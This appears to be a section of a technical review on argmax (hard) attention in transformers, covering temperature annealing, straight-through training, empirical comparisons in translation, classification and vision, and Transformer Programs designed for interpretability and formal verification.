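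A network can keep its attention weights mixed during annealing by shrinking its scores. Softmax weights depend only on the scores divided by the temperature τ, so making the scores ten times smaller cancels a tenfold drop in τ. In the example with a correct output of 2, shrinking the scores this way lowers the soft loss. The hard model is then left with a very small gap between scores, so its choice is sensitive to rounding.

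*Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026) describes straight-through methods as splitting softmax's temperature in two. The forward pass uses zero temperature, which gives hard choices, while the backward pass uses a positive temperature, where gradients still exist. Havrylov and Titov could therefore use a backward temperature of 1.2, the best value in their search, without using mixtures in the forward pass.

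### How cold is cold enough

The final temperature should be low enough for the soft model to behave like the hard one. Suppose one of n positions leads all others by at least the score gap γ. Relative to the leader, each rival contributes at most e^(−γ/τ) to the softmax denominator, so the leader's weight is at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−γ/τ))

With a gap of 1 and τ = 0.1, this guarantees a weight of 0.9993 for 16 positions, 0.915 for 2,048 positions and 0.02 for a million. To guarantee a weight of 0.99, γ/τ must be at least 7.3 for 16 positions and 12.2 for 2,048. This minimum ratio grows with the logarithm of n, so a temperature that works on short training sequences can fail on longer ones.

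Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, measured this effect with the card game SET. Six networks learned to tell whether any two cards on a table complete a set with a card in hand. They trained on tables of 8 cards, and their accuracy fell to 72.0% on tables of 364. Multiplying the scores by 2, 4 and 8, which is the same as lowering the temperature, raised accuracy to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. At zero temperature, accuracy was 99.8%, with no retraining.

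For whole transformers, Yang and colleagues start from a limit that Michael Hahn proved in 2020. If a soft-attention transformer has fixed parameters, bounded position encodings and operations that amplify changes by at most a bounded factor, then changing one of n input symbols changes any output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. In a hard-attention transformer, the same change can alter the output by a fixed amount however long the input is. A soft-attention transformer must therefore break one of these conditions to imitate it, for example by lowering its temperature as inputs grow.

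Yang and colleagues then work out how low a temperature suffices for softmax to replace average-hard attention with the same parameters. Each layer adds an error proportional to n·e^(−γ/τ) and passes on the error from earlier layers, multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/τ. Cooling shrinks the first error but magnifies the second. The exponential falls faster, so a low enough temperature keeps the total small. For a network whose gap is at least γ on every input of length n, 1/τ needs to grow no faster than

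(1/γ) · log(n·x / γ)

where x is the largest number in the initial token vectors, or 1 if that is larger. The constant in front depends exponentially on the number of layers.

A positive gap always exists for strings of a fixed length, because there are finitely many of them, but it need not exist for continuous inputs. In the earlier three-key example, the gap shrinks to 0 at x = 0.5, where the hard head's output jumps. A softmax head's output changes smoothly with x at every positive temperature, so no such temperature makes it match the hard head for every x.

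Lowering the softmax temperature doesn't break ties. To imitate leftmost attention, which picks the first of the tied positions, Yang and colleagues subtract j/(2n) from the score of position j in a sequence of length n, then multiply the result by a large factor. They assume that any two different scores for a query differ by at least 1. For the scores (3, 7, 4, 7) and values (1, 5, 2, 9), the subtraction gives 2.875, 6.75, 3.625 and 6.5. With a factor of 24, softmax attention then outputs about 5.01, close to the leftmost answer of 5. A similar subtraction built tie-breaking into the whole-number scores for the solver.

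### Hardening gradually or starting hard

Jerad and colleagues wrote in 2025 that transformers with hard attention are infeasible to train in practice because hard attention is discrete. In *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), Brösamle trained hard-attention language models with up to 834 million parameters. From 77 million parameters on, these models matched the loss of softmax transformers with 55 to 57% of their parameters.

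In these models, every query and key is a vector of 64 numbers, each −1 or 1. Attention copies the value from the latest earlier position whose key matches the query exactly, or returns zeros if there is none. In training, a straight-through estimator passes gradients through the rounding to −1 or 1, and a soft substitute replaces the exact match. The substitute scans back from the latest position, and the weight it gives to one position reduces what remains for earlier ones. A threshold c on the dot product and a sharpness α, which acts as an inverse temperature, control how strict the soft match is.

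An exact match has a dot product of 64, and the next highest possible value is 62. Training starts with c = 0, so partial matches count, and raises c to 63. It then raises α from 0.125 to 10, but caps it at 2 in the backward pass. Early in training, the soft model had a far lower loss than the hard model with the same parameters, but by the end the two losses were nearly identical.

With this recipe, Brösamle's 77-million-parameter model reached a validation loss of 3.542. Without the cap on the backward sharpness, gradients for the queries and keys vanished and the loss was 3.67. With exact matching in the forward pass from the first step, and c = 63 and α = 2 in the backward pass, the loss was 5.497. No query ever matched a key, so the model trained as if it had no attention. The substitute's gradient was also practically zero, because the dot product of two random vectors of this kind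 is typically within about 8 of zero, far below the threshold of 63.

Training with hard choices from the start can work. Mohsenvand trained a different kind of layer with hard choices from the first update, using sigmoid slopes in the backward pass. The layer counts the items that pass two learned yes-or-no tests and outputs only comparisons between such counts. One task was to pick the highest-priority item from a set. After training on sets of at most 16 items, the layer was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every tested size up to 16,384, with all ten random initializations.

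A likely reason for the difference is how often the initial choices carry information. A simple yes-or-no test passes some items and fails others even before training, while an exact match on 64 coordinates almost never occurs by chance. An ordinary argmax head falls between the two. It always copies some value, so its output can't get stuck at zero, but its first choices may be useless and its straight-through gradients can push it in the wrong direction.

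Soft training can also produce a good hard model without annealing. When Mohsenvand trained the counting network with soft counts, its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096 items. With hard counts, the same parameters gave the right answer on at least 99.96% of sets at every size. Brösamle saw a similar effect in a model that stores pairs of symbols and recalls one symbol from the other. After training on eight pairs, the model recalled up to 4,096 pairs almost perfectly with exact matching, but only up to a few hundred with the underlying soft attention, which still gave small weights to other positions.

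Replacing softmax with argmax doesn't fix scores that rank positions wrongly. Mohsenvand also trained softmax networks on the highest-priority task, and their learned scores contained errors that depended on an item's class. The errors were 0.2 to 0.6% of the priority range, too small to matter in sets of 16. With argmax in place of softmax, the networks were right on 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items, because the gaps between the top priorities in such large sets are smaller than the errors.

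## What argmax attention costs in translation, text classification and vision

Verifying a hard-attention network is of little use if it performs much worse than a softmax network. In Brösamle's 2026 experiments, a hard-attention language model needed about 1.8 times as many parameters as a softmax model to reach the same loss. Most other direct comparisons on natural data date from 2017 to 2020, and their results range from no measurable drop in performance to a drop of several points. None of these studies formally verified its network.

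### A translation decoder with hard attention

In a translation transformer, the encoder processes the source sentence and the decoder generates the translation one token at a time, using self-attention over the tokens generated so far and cross-attention over the encoder's output. In *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) made both kinds of decoder attention hard and kept softmax in the encoder.

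During training, each query sampled one position from its softmax weights, and a straight-through estimator supplied the gradient. After training, the decoder took the argmax of the raw scores without computing the softmax.

Xu and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. These are the results on the WMT 2017 news translation tasks:

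| Language | Training pairs (millions) | From English, softmax | From English, hard | Into English, softmax | Into English, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.85 | 27.48 | 27.56 | 32.89 | 32.68 |
| Finnish | 2.63 | 22.23 | 22.15 | 26.15 | 26.03 |
| Latvian | 4.46 | 16.38 | 16.43 | 18.12 | 18.20 |
| Russian | 25.00 | 28.20 | 28.04 | 31.52 | 31.30 |
| Turkish | 0.20 | 15.79 | 15.81 | 15.58 | 15.69 |
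| Czech | 52.02 | 21.89 | 21.78 | 27.62 | 27.36 |

Hard attention scored higher in five of the twelve directions. The average score fell by 0.07 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On the 2014 tasks, the standard-sized model went from 27.55 to 27.73 for English to German and from 39.54 to 39.39 for English to French. A larger model went from 28.63 to 28.42 for English to German and from 41.52 to 41.81 for English to French. Xu and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, but the differences are small and go in both directions across many comparisons, so a hidden loss of more than a few tenths of a point seems unlikely.

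With the hard decoder, the model also translated 1.43 times as fast on one graphics card, at 214.5 sentences per second instead of 150.2. Computing the scores took as long as before, but finding the largest score took a third as long as scaling and normalizing them, and copying one value took a quarter as long as averaging all the values.

Training with hard choices was necessary for this result. When Xu and colleagues switched the ordinary softmax model's decoder to argmax without retraining, the model's English–German score fell by about 1.2 points to 26.30. The model trained with hard choices scored 27.73 with hard decoding and 27.80 with soft decoding.

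### Why the encoder is harder

Making the encoder's attention hard as well lowered the English–German score to 26.60, almost a point below the softmax model. This added little speed, because the encoder runs only once per sentence while the decoder runs once per token.

Xu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The encoder may be harder to train because its gradients arrive only through the decoder's cross-attention, which also uses hard attention. It may also need to attend to more tokens than it has heads, since each hard head attends to only one.

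One weakness of the second explanation is that eight heads let a token collect information from eight others in one layer, and from eight more through each of those in the next, so two layers can reach up to 81 tokens, more than most sentences contain. But a hard encoder can't take a plain average over many tokens in one step, and it may need to. Training the encoder with soft attention and gradually hardening it would help distinguish the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues left the hard encoder to future work.

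The encoder and decoder also do different jobs. A soft encoder mixes the context of the sentence into each word's vector, so the decoder's cross-attention can copy a vector that already contains that context. The encoder's own attention has to do the mixing. This suggests that selecting a single position reduces performance only slightly where another part of the network has already gathered the context. The older experiments with recurrent networks and image features fit that pattern.

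The translation model that kept its accuracy still has exponentials throughout its encoder, so a solver can't represent the whole network exactly. At most, the solver could check the decoder alone over some region of encoder outputs, and it would still have to handle the decoder's query-key products and layer normalization.

### Losses caused by the training objective

Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, asked whether hard attention did worse because selecting one position is a poor model or because such models are hard to optimize. They used recurrent networks, in which the encoder passes context along the sentence before attention is applied. One task was German–English translation. The other was answering questions about images, where attention chooses among objects that a separate network has detected. All versions had the same architecture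 and number of parameters at test time:

| Training method | Translation (BLEU) | Image questions (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 32.77 | 58.93 |
| Hard attention, one sampled position | 31.00 | 56.30 |
| Hard attention, all positions enumerated | 31.40 | 57.60 |
| Exact marginal likelihood | 33.29 | 60.33 |
| Variational attention, one sampled position | 33.30 | 57.52 |

Enumerating every position removes REINFORCE's sampling noise, but in translation it recovered only 0.40 of the 1.77 points that hard attention had lost, so most of the loss had another cause.

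That cause appears to be the training objective. Suppose a head gives equal weight to two positions, and the correct word has a probability of 0.9 if the head reads the first and 0.01 if it reads the second. Exact marginal likelihood averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, giving a loss of 0.79. The usual hard-attention objective averages the logarithms instead, giving a loss of 2.36. This heavily penalizes any weight on an unhelpful position, which pushes the head to commit to one position. After training, the entropy of the attention weights, which is 0 when all the weight is on one position, was 0.05 for enumerated hard attention, 0.82 for marginal likelihood and 1.24 for soft attention.

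Variational attention still averages logarithms, but it samples the positions from a second network. During training, this network takes the correct output as an input, so the sampled positions are better. With this method, translation scored above the soft attention baseline even with one sample per step, but visual question answering still scored below it.

The best of these networks do not use argmax at test time. Deng and colleagues computed a prediction for each position and averaged the predictions, weighted by attention. For the networks trained with the hard objective, this is nearly the same as reading one position, because almost all the weight is on one position. The other latent-alignment networks needed more than one position to perform well. So the experiment shows that a better objective can beat soft attention, but not that a network reading a single position can do so.

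Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018), in *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, found a similar split on tasks that turn one string of characters into another. The tasks were predicting a word's pronunciation, writing names in another script and inflecting words for grammar. The figures below are for their larger models, which had 8.6 million parameters:

| Training method | Words mispronounced (%) | Names correct (%) | Inflections correct (%) |
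|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 28.6 | 40.5 | 92.2 |
| Hard attention, exact sum over positions | 28.2 | 41.1 | 93.6 |
| Hard attention, REINFORCE | 29.7 | 36.9 | 92.8 |

With REINFORCE, training was unstable and some runs seemed to get stuck. Training with the exact sum converged faster and did better on every dataset. The results are averages over two pronunciation dictionaries, 11 language pairs for names and 51 languages for inflection, so the advantage does not come from one lucky run, although Wu and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds. The final prediction is again a mixture over positions.

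In *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, Wu and Cotterell (2019) required the selected position to move through the input strictly in order. They again summed exactly over all permitted alignments and set a new state of the art on inflection.

Exact sums over attention choices are hard to extend to transformers. Wu and colleagues say their method is often ten times slower than soft attention, even with only one attention step per output character. Deng and colleagues estimated that the best translation transformers of 2018 made the equivalent of 150 attention queries per word, which is far too many to sum over every combination of choices. Xu and colleagues avoided the sum by using straight-through gradients.

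### Sentiment analysis with a minimal transformer

*Clustering in Pure-Attention Hardmax Transformers and Its Role in Sentiment Analysis* (Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua, 2024) describes a much simpler network, with hard attention in every layer, that classifies IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Each word becomes a vector that serves as its query, key and value. In each of eight identical layers, every word's vector moves part of the way toward the vector with which it has the largest dot product. The network then averages the vectors and uses a straight boundary to separate the two classes.

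Alcalde and colleagues trained the model with softmax at a temperature of 0.001 and found that replacing softmax with argmax barely changed the training loss. On 15,000 test reviews, accuracy rose from about 80% with d = 2 to about 90% with d = 16. They report no ordinary softmax baseline and no repeated runs, so these figures don't show how hard attention affected accuracy.

These results also provide little evidence about learning to attend. The attention layers contain a single trained number, the step size, while the word vectors contain 1.9 million at d = 16. At such a low temperature, the choice of position gets almost no gradient, but the word vectors are still trained because they are also the values. Averaging word vectors already classifies sentiment reasonably well, so without an attention-free baseline it is unclear how much the eight layers add.

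The network has no feed-forward layers and its normalization only divides by a constant, both of which would help a solver. It shares weight equally among tied words, but most ties should be harmless because they typically occur between identical vectors, either those of repeated words or those of the filler that pads short reviews. A solver would still have to handle the query-key products, and a review of 128 words requires 16,384 scores per layer.

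### Selecting one place in an image

Yan, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Multi-scale Attention Networks for Action Recognition*, compared soft and hard attention in a recurrent network that recognizes actions in video. A pretrained image network turns each frame into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors, and attention weights the 49 locations or selects one of them. The table gives accuracy for UCF Sports and HMDB51 and mean average precision for Olympic Sports, all in percent:

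| Attention | UCF Sports | Olympic Sports | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 81.1 | 82.4 | 43.8 |
| Hard, REINFORCE | 82.0 | 77.1 | 41.5 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.3 | 76.0 | 82.3 | 44.0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, learned temperature | 82.0 | 82.7 | 44.2 |

The UCF Sports test set has only about 38 videos, so one video is worth 2.6 points and most of the differences in that column mean little. On HMDB51, which has 1,530 test videos, the best Gumbel version classified about six more videos correctly than soft attention. Each result comes from a single run. The clearest result is that REINFORCE did worse than soft attention on the two larger datasets. On HMDB51 it also converged more slowly than Gumbel-softmax with a learned temperature, and its training loss oscillated more.

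The Gumbel versions still output a mixture of locations because their formula for the attention weights has no rounding step, although Yan and colleagues describe them as hard attention. Only the REINFORCE version clearly selects one location, and it is the one that lost accuracy. Even then, the selected feature vector contains information from a large area of the frame around that location, because it comes from a deep image network.

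*Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) applied hard attention to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Its best models put the correct label first for 75% of images and among the top five for 91%, while attending to less than a third of each image. This narrowed but did not close the accuracy gap with common ImageNet models. Training again depended on a good start, so Elsayed and colleagues pretrained the network with class labels alone to find useful initial locations before using a REINFORCE-style method.

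### Top-k attention in language models

Recent work on pretrained language models mostly uses top-k attention, which applies softmax to the k highest-scoring positions. This is the same as argmax attention only when k = 1. Any larger k requires computing exponentials, so the exact encodings no longer apply. *AxFormer* (2020) calls its attention "hard" even though it keeps 30 positions, which can mislead readers.

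The results show how concentrated attention is. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) found that performance on a standard set of benchmarks levels off at k below 10, whatever the model's size. Ten positions were also enough to find a planted fact in a million-token text every time. Longer answers needed more positions. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended responses, keeping 2% of the context (200 positions in a 10,000-token context) gave 95% of the full model's performance.

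Layers differ in how much selection they tolerate, so applying one rule to every layer looks unwise, but the studies disagree about which layers are sensitive. *Kascade* (2025) reports that the top 256 tokens hold 95% of the attention weight in almost every layer and head, except in the first layer, where the weights are much flatter, so its method keeps full attention there. With *AxFormer*, the losses were greatest when selection extended to the deeper layers, and accuracy improved when only the layers that benefited used it.

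Choosing by score can also pick the wrong positions. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) had pretrained models keep four of 24 candidate tokens and compared every possible set of four. Ranking tokens by their exact individual effects often missed the best set. For the small language model SmolLM2, the best set reduced the change in the model's output by at least a further 10% in 55 of 60 cases, though the absolute differences were tiny. The same problem can arise in a layer with several heads, even if each head reads only one token, because their selections act together. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues lost more than a point when they hardened a softmax model without retraining it.

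### What a single position cannot supply

Better training can't remove every loss, because a single hard head can't mix information from several positions. Suppose a word has appeared four times in a text, followed three times by "tea" and once by "coffee". A head that averages over the four occurrences can pass on the proportions, 75% and 25%, while a hard head that copies from the latest occurrence passes on only one of the two words.

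Averaging over exact matches is not always enough either. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studies small transformers that predict the next symbol in synthetic sequences. With very sharp attention, a constructed model counts what followed earlier exact matches. It predicts poorly in short sequences because they contain few such matches. When the sharpness adapts to the sequence, the model also uses matches of shorter contexts and comes close to the best possible prediction. Trained softmax transformers learned similar smoothing.

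Natural text contains many contexts that have occurred only once or twice, so language models probably need this kind of smoothing more than translation decoders do. Brösamle's models copy only from the latest exact match, so their other layers and heads have to make up for the missing averages, which may be why they need some of the extra parameters.

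## Transformer Programs: networks trained to become fully discrete

To build Transformer Programs, Friedman and colleagues restricted every part of a transformer to operations with a direct equivalent in Python, so that people could read the trained network as code. The trained layers have no query-key products, layer normalization or vectors of real numbers, all of which make verification harder and can still appear in a network with hard attention. The aim was interpretability, but the restrictions also suit a solver, because almost every value the network computes comes from a finite set.

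The design borrows from RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to transformer components. An earlier compiler, Tracr, turns hand-written RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues do the reverse, training the weights by gradient descent and then converting them into a program with a fixed procedure.

### The parts of the network

An ordinary transformer stores many pieces of information in overlapping coordinates of the vector at each position. A Transformer Program gives each piece its own named variable and its own block of coordinates. A categorical variable with k possible values is a one-hot vector of k coordinates. The input has two such variables, the token and its position. Every head and feed-forward layer appends its output as a new variable, which later steps never overwrite. A network with L layers of H categorical heads and no feed-forward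 layers therefore ends with 2 + LH variables, or (2 + LH)k coordinates.

Each head has three gates, one each for its query, key and value. A gate has one entry per available variable, with a single 1 marking the variable that the head reads. The gates become constants after training, so they add no choices to a solver's formula.

The head's predicate matrix determines which queries match which keys. It is a k × k table of zeros and ones, with one row for each query value and exactly one 1 in each row. For example, if the row for the letter a has its 1 in the column for a, a query with value a matches every key with value a. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Hard attention then copies the value from one matching position, chosen by the nearest-match rule described earlier.

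Letting each query value match only one key value keeps the code short but rules out some useful patterns. RASP programs for sorting, for example, let each number attend to all smaller numbers. In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues let a query value match several key values. Accuracy was similar, but the programs were harder to understand.

Counting heads use the same kind of predicate matrix but add up the values at all matching positions. The input includes a numerical variable that always equals 1, so a head that reads it returns the number of matches. If every symbol matches itself, the head counts how often each symbol occurs. In MILP, this count is the sum of the 0-or-1 variables that record matches. A head in a later layer can add up earlier counts, so its output can reach N² for inputs of length N, but it is still a whole number with a known bound.

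A feed-forward layer reads two variables and outputs one new categorical variable. During training, it is a small neural network that ends in a relaxed choice among k values. After training, the conversion procedure runs this network on every possible pair of inputs and stores the results in a lookup table. With k = 16, a table that reads two categorical variables has 256 entries. In one bracket-matching program, such a table reads the current and previous brackets and outputs the code 13 if they form a mismatched pair such as "(}". A head in the next layer attends to positions with code 13 and so passes the information that the string is already invalid to later positions.

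The final classifier scores each class by adding up a learned weight for each variable's value, then picks the class with the highest score. The weights remain real numbers, but they are constants, so the scores are linear in the network's variables.

### A two-head program, step by step

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the design with sequences that alternate between letters and numbers and end with a letter. The network must output the number that followed this letter earlier in the sequence, or "unknown" if the letter is new. The vocabulary has four letters and four numbers, and sequences have up to ten tokens. The network has two layers with one head each, no feed-forward layers and k = 10. Each position can attend only to earlier positions.

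In the trained network, the first-layer head uses positions as queries and keys, and tokens as values. Its predicate matrix pairs position 2 with position 1, position 3 with position 2, and so on, so the head copies the previous token. The second-layer head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. Its predicate matrix pairs each letter with itself, so the head finds a position right after an earlier occurrence of the current letter and copies the token there.

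With a start token at position 0, the input a1b2b2a gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of the previous-token head | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Output of the matching head | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

At position 7, the query is `a`. Only position 2, among earlier positions, has `a` as its previous token, so the matching head copies the `1` at position 2, the correct answer. If the final letter were `c`, no key would match and the head would copy the start token, which the classifier can map to "unknown".

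One rule in the learned program looks like a mistake. The first predicate matrix pairs position 9 with position 0 instead of position 8. But position 9 can only hold the final letter of a full-length sequence, and the matching head needs the previous token only at positions that hold numbers. The rule therefore never affects the output, so nothing in training would correct it.

The program was right on every example in the test set. Even for this small network, training had to search a space of about 2 × 10²² possible programs, not counting the classifier. The first head has 2³ possible gate settings and 10¹⁰ possible predicate matrices, and the second has 3³ and 10¹⁰.

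### The training recipe

Since the gates and predicate matrices are discrete, training has to relax the weights as well as the attention choices. The network stores real-valued scores for the options in each gate and each row of a predicate matrix. At every training step, Gumbel-softmax turns these scores into one soft sample of the weights. Gumbel-softmax also relaxes the choice of which position to attend to. Early in training, a head can therefore read a mixture of tokens and positions, match each query value to a mixture of key values, and average over many positions.

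The temperature falls geometrically from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 epochs (passes through the training data), halving about every 30 epochs. It reaches 1 after about 48 epochs and 0.1 after about 149. Suppose a query has eight keys, one with a score of 1 and the others with 0. Ignoring the noise, the key that scores 1 gets 17% of the attention at the starting temperature, compared with an equal share of 12.5%, and over 99.9% at a temperature of 0.1.

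Friedman and colleagues trained each network from five random starting points and kept the best one. They then replaced every relaxed choice with an argmax and converted the result to Python. Each run took five to fifteen minutes on one graphics card.

The direct translation can be long. The best program for matching one type of bracket had 9,975 lines, which simple pruning reduced to 892.

### Results on algorithms and text

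For most algorithmic tasks, the inputs had at most eight tokens from a vocabulary of eight. The two bracket tasks used sequences of up to 16. Each task had 16,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Half of the heads and feed-forward layers worked with numerical variables, and a second experiment made all of them categorical:

| Task | Token accuracy (%) | Without numerical components (%) |
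|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79 | 99.75 |
| Count each symbol (histogram) | 100.0 | 83.20 |
| Count the symbols that occur equally often (double histogram) | 98.40 | 55.89 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.99 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69 | 64.13 |
| Match one type of bracket | 99.30 | 99.43 |
| Match two types of brackets | 99.09 | 99.17 |

Token accuracy exceeded 99% on five of the seven tasks. This metric scores each output position separately, so a partly wrong answer still gets partial credit. For each task, Friedman and colleagues tried about eight architectures with five starting points each and reported the best of these roughly 40 runs.

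Removing the numerical components lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points on the three tasks that depend on counting and made almost no difference on the other four. Counting heads are therefore worth including in a network meant for verification, especially as they add little to the solver's work.

The learned programs were larger than necessary. RASP solutions for sorting and reversal need two layers with one head each, while the best trained networks used three layers with eight heads each. The extra heads give a solver more choices to examine. A smaller sorting program, with two layers of four heads, still exceeded 99% accuracy but relied on many partial rules. One of its heads checks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, then raises the corresponding class scores. Such rules can together be right on most short inputs without implementing a general sorting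 method.

Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks, but not on the histogram tasks. Longer inputs and larger vocabularies made training harder. When the maximum length and vocabulary size both rose from 8 to 16, accuracy fell for both kinds of network, but it fell more for Transformer Programs. In the hardest setting, Transformer Programs trailed standard transformers by more than 50 points.

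The first experiment on natural text was named entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places, organizations and other entities. A one-hot variable for 10,000 words would be too large, so the network learned to represent each word with several smaller variables. The best version used four variables with 32 values each. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a rule that gives each word its most common label. Most of the advantage over the standard transformer came from higher recall (71.8% versus 62.7%).

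The comparison used small networks trained on about 14,000 sentences, with no pretraining apart from their initial word vectors. With so little data, the discrete restrictions may have reduced overfitting. The result doesn't show that a discrete network can match a large pretrained one.

Text classification gave closer results:

| Task | Word counts only (%) | Standard transformer (%) | Transformer Program (%) |
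|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Film reviews | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjectivity | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

On the film review and subjectivity tasks, a model that ignores word order did about as well as either transformer, so these tasks are poor tests of learned attention. Question classification depends more on context, and the Transformer Program scored three points lower than the standard transformer on it.

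### Why reversal fails at larger sizes

Poor accuracy could mean that the architecture can't represent a solution or that training can't find it. Friedman and colleagues separated these explanations with the reversal task, using sequences of up to 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16. A two-layer Transformer Program can solve the task as follows:

1. A length head copies the position of the end token to every position.
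2. A feed-forward layer subtracts the current position from the end position.
3. A copying head fetches the token at the resulting position.

For the string abbc, the letters are at positions 1 to 4 and the end token is at position 5. At position 1, the subtraction gives 4, so the copying head outputs c.

Friedman and colleagues set some parts of this solution by hand, started the rest at random and trained the network for 100 epochs. They could set only the gates, which determine what each component reads, and the predicate matrices of the two heads. The contents of the feed-forward table and the classifier always started at random.

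| Parts left random | Token accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| All gates and predicate matrices | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| None of them | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Gates of the length head | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Predicate matrix of the length head | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| Gates of the feed-forward layer | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Gates of the copying head | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| Predicate matrix of the copying head | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |

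The hand-set networks came close to perfect accuracy in two of three runs, so the architecture can represent the solution. Training could produce the subtraction table and usually found which variables the feed-forward layer should read. The main difficulty was finding the attention patterns.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails if even one attention component starts at random. Their results support this for three of the four components, but not for the predicate matrix in the length head. When that matrix started at random, one run still reached 99.1%, and the other two runs did about as well as the worst run with everything set by hand.

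The difference between the two predicate matrices may come from how much each depends on other parts that are still untrained. Every row of the length head's matrix has the same target, the end token, and correcting one row immediately helps all positions that hold the corresponding symbol. The copying head's matrix has to fit the numbers that the feed-forward layer produces, and that layer is still being trained. Any consistent numbering would work, but neither the matrix nor the layer gets a reliable training signal until the other has begun to settle on one.

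Wrong gates cause a similar problem. If the copying head reads the wrong variable, even a perfect subtraction table doesn't help, so there is little training signal for learning the table. Lowering the temperature at that stage would lock in the wrong choice. Setting everything by hand except the copying head's gates, which were left random, gave lower accuracy than leaving everything random.

### Mixing softmax with sparsemax

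Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, changed the relaxation to make this search easier. They kept the Gumbel noise and the temperature schedule from 3.0 to 0.01, but replaced softmax with a mixture:

(1 − α) · softmax + α · sparsemax, where α = (τ₁ − τ) / (τ₁ − τ₂)

As the temperature τ falls from τ₁ to τ₂, α rises from 0 to 1. Training therefore starts with pure softmax and ends with pure sparsemax. (An appendix to the paper reverses the two ends of this formula, which would put sparsemax first.)

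For scores of (2, 1, 0) and a temperature of 2, softmax gives weights of (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) and sparsemax gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). At a temperature of 1, softmax gives (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and sparsemax gives (1, 0, 0). Without noise, sparsemax matches argmax exactly when the gap between the top two scores is at least as large as the temperature, but its gradient is then zero. The softmax part still supplies a gradient until α reaches 1.

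Lai-Dang and colleagues also changed both kinds of attention head. Categorical heads blend the original matching rule with attention based on continuous scores, and a learned gate sets the proportions. Counting heads add position encodings to the values they sum. An experiment on frequency ranking tested every combination of the three changes:

| Changes to the heads | Gumbel-softmax only (%) | Softmax-sparsemax mixture (%) |
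|---|---|---|
| None | 76.44 | 73.61 |
| Position encodings | 76.26 | 75.01 |
| Blended attention | 77.34 | 78.25 |
| Both | 78.62 | 80.80 |

All three changes together raised accuracy by 4.4 points, but the new relaxation can't account for most of the gain. It lowered accuracy in the first two rows and raised it in the last two, for an average change of −0.25 points. Blended attention raised accuracy in every comparison, by an average of 3.4 points. Lai-Dang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between random starting points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

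The new relaxation did shorten programs. Used alone, it reduced the frequency-ranking program from 1,334 lines to 920. With both changes to the heads already in place, it reduced the program only from 938 lines to 894.

The largest reported gain was on the double histogram, from 66.78% to 91.81%. But the original Transformer Programs had reached 98.40% on that task, so the gain depends on an unusually weak rerun of the baseline. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples per task instead of 16,000, which may partly explain the weak rerun. On named entity recognition, their F1 score was 75.1, compared with 75.8 for their rerun of the original design. Lee and colleagues did not reproduce the improvement on frequency ranking. Their own implementation of the three changes averaged 64.98%, compared with 81.78% for the original recipe.

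The changes to the heads bring back some verification difficulties that the original design avoids. A blend of two attention patterns is hard attention only if the gate is 0 or 1 or both patterns select the same position. The continuous scores need their own encoding, and sums that include position encodings are no longer whole-number counts. Lai-Dang and colleagues print programs that contain only matching rules, and they report no direct comparison between the outputs of the blended network and those of the extracted code. A proof about the code would therefore apply to the network only after a separate check.

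### Real-valued variables and slower annealing

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to numerical data in *Weights to Code*. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single real number. Gates again select what each component reads, and hard attention copies a number from one position to another. Small feed-forward networks, usually with two inputs, do the arithmetic, and a linear output layer combines the results.

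The attention scores are no longer just 0 or 1. A head turns its query number and key number into vectors with piecewise-linear functions, takes their dot product and adds a learned bias for the distance between the two positions. This reintroduces products of unknowns, but fewer than in a standard head. Within one linear piece of each function, every coordinate of the query vector depends linearly on the query number, and every coordinate of the key vector on the key number, so the dot product contains only one product of unknowns, however long the vectors are. For the 16-token network described earlier, that means 2,048 products instead of 16,384, plus binary variables to identify the linear pieces.

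Zhang and colleagues used the softmax-sparsemax mixture for both gates and attention and lowered the temperature geometrically from 10.0 to 0.1. Training normally lasted 50 epochs. Because α depends linearly on the temperature, which falls quickly at first, sparsemax made up half the mixture after about seven epochs.

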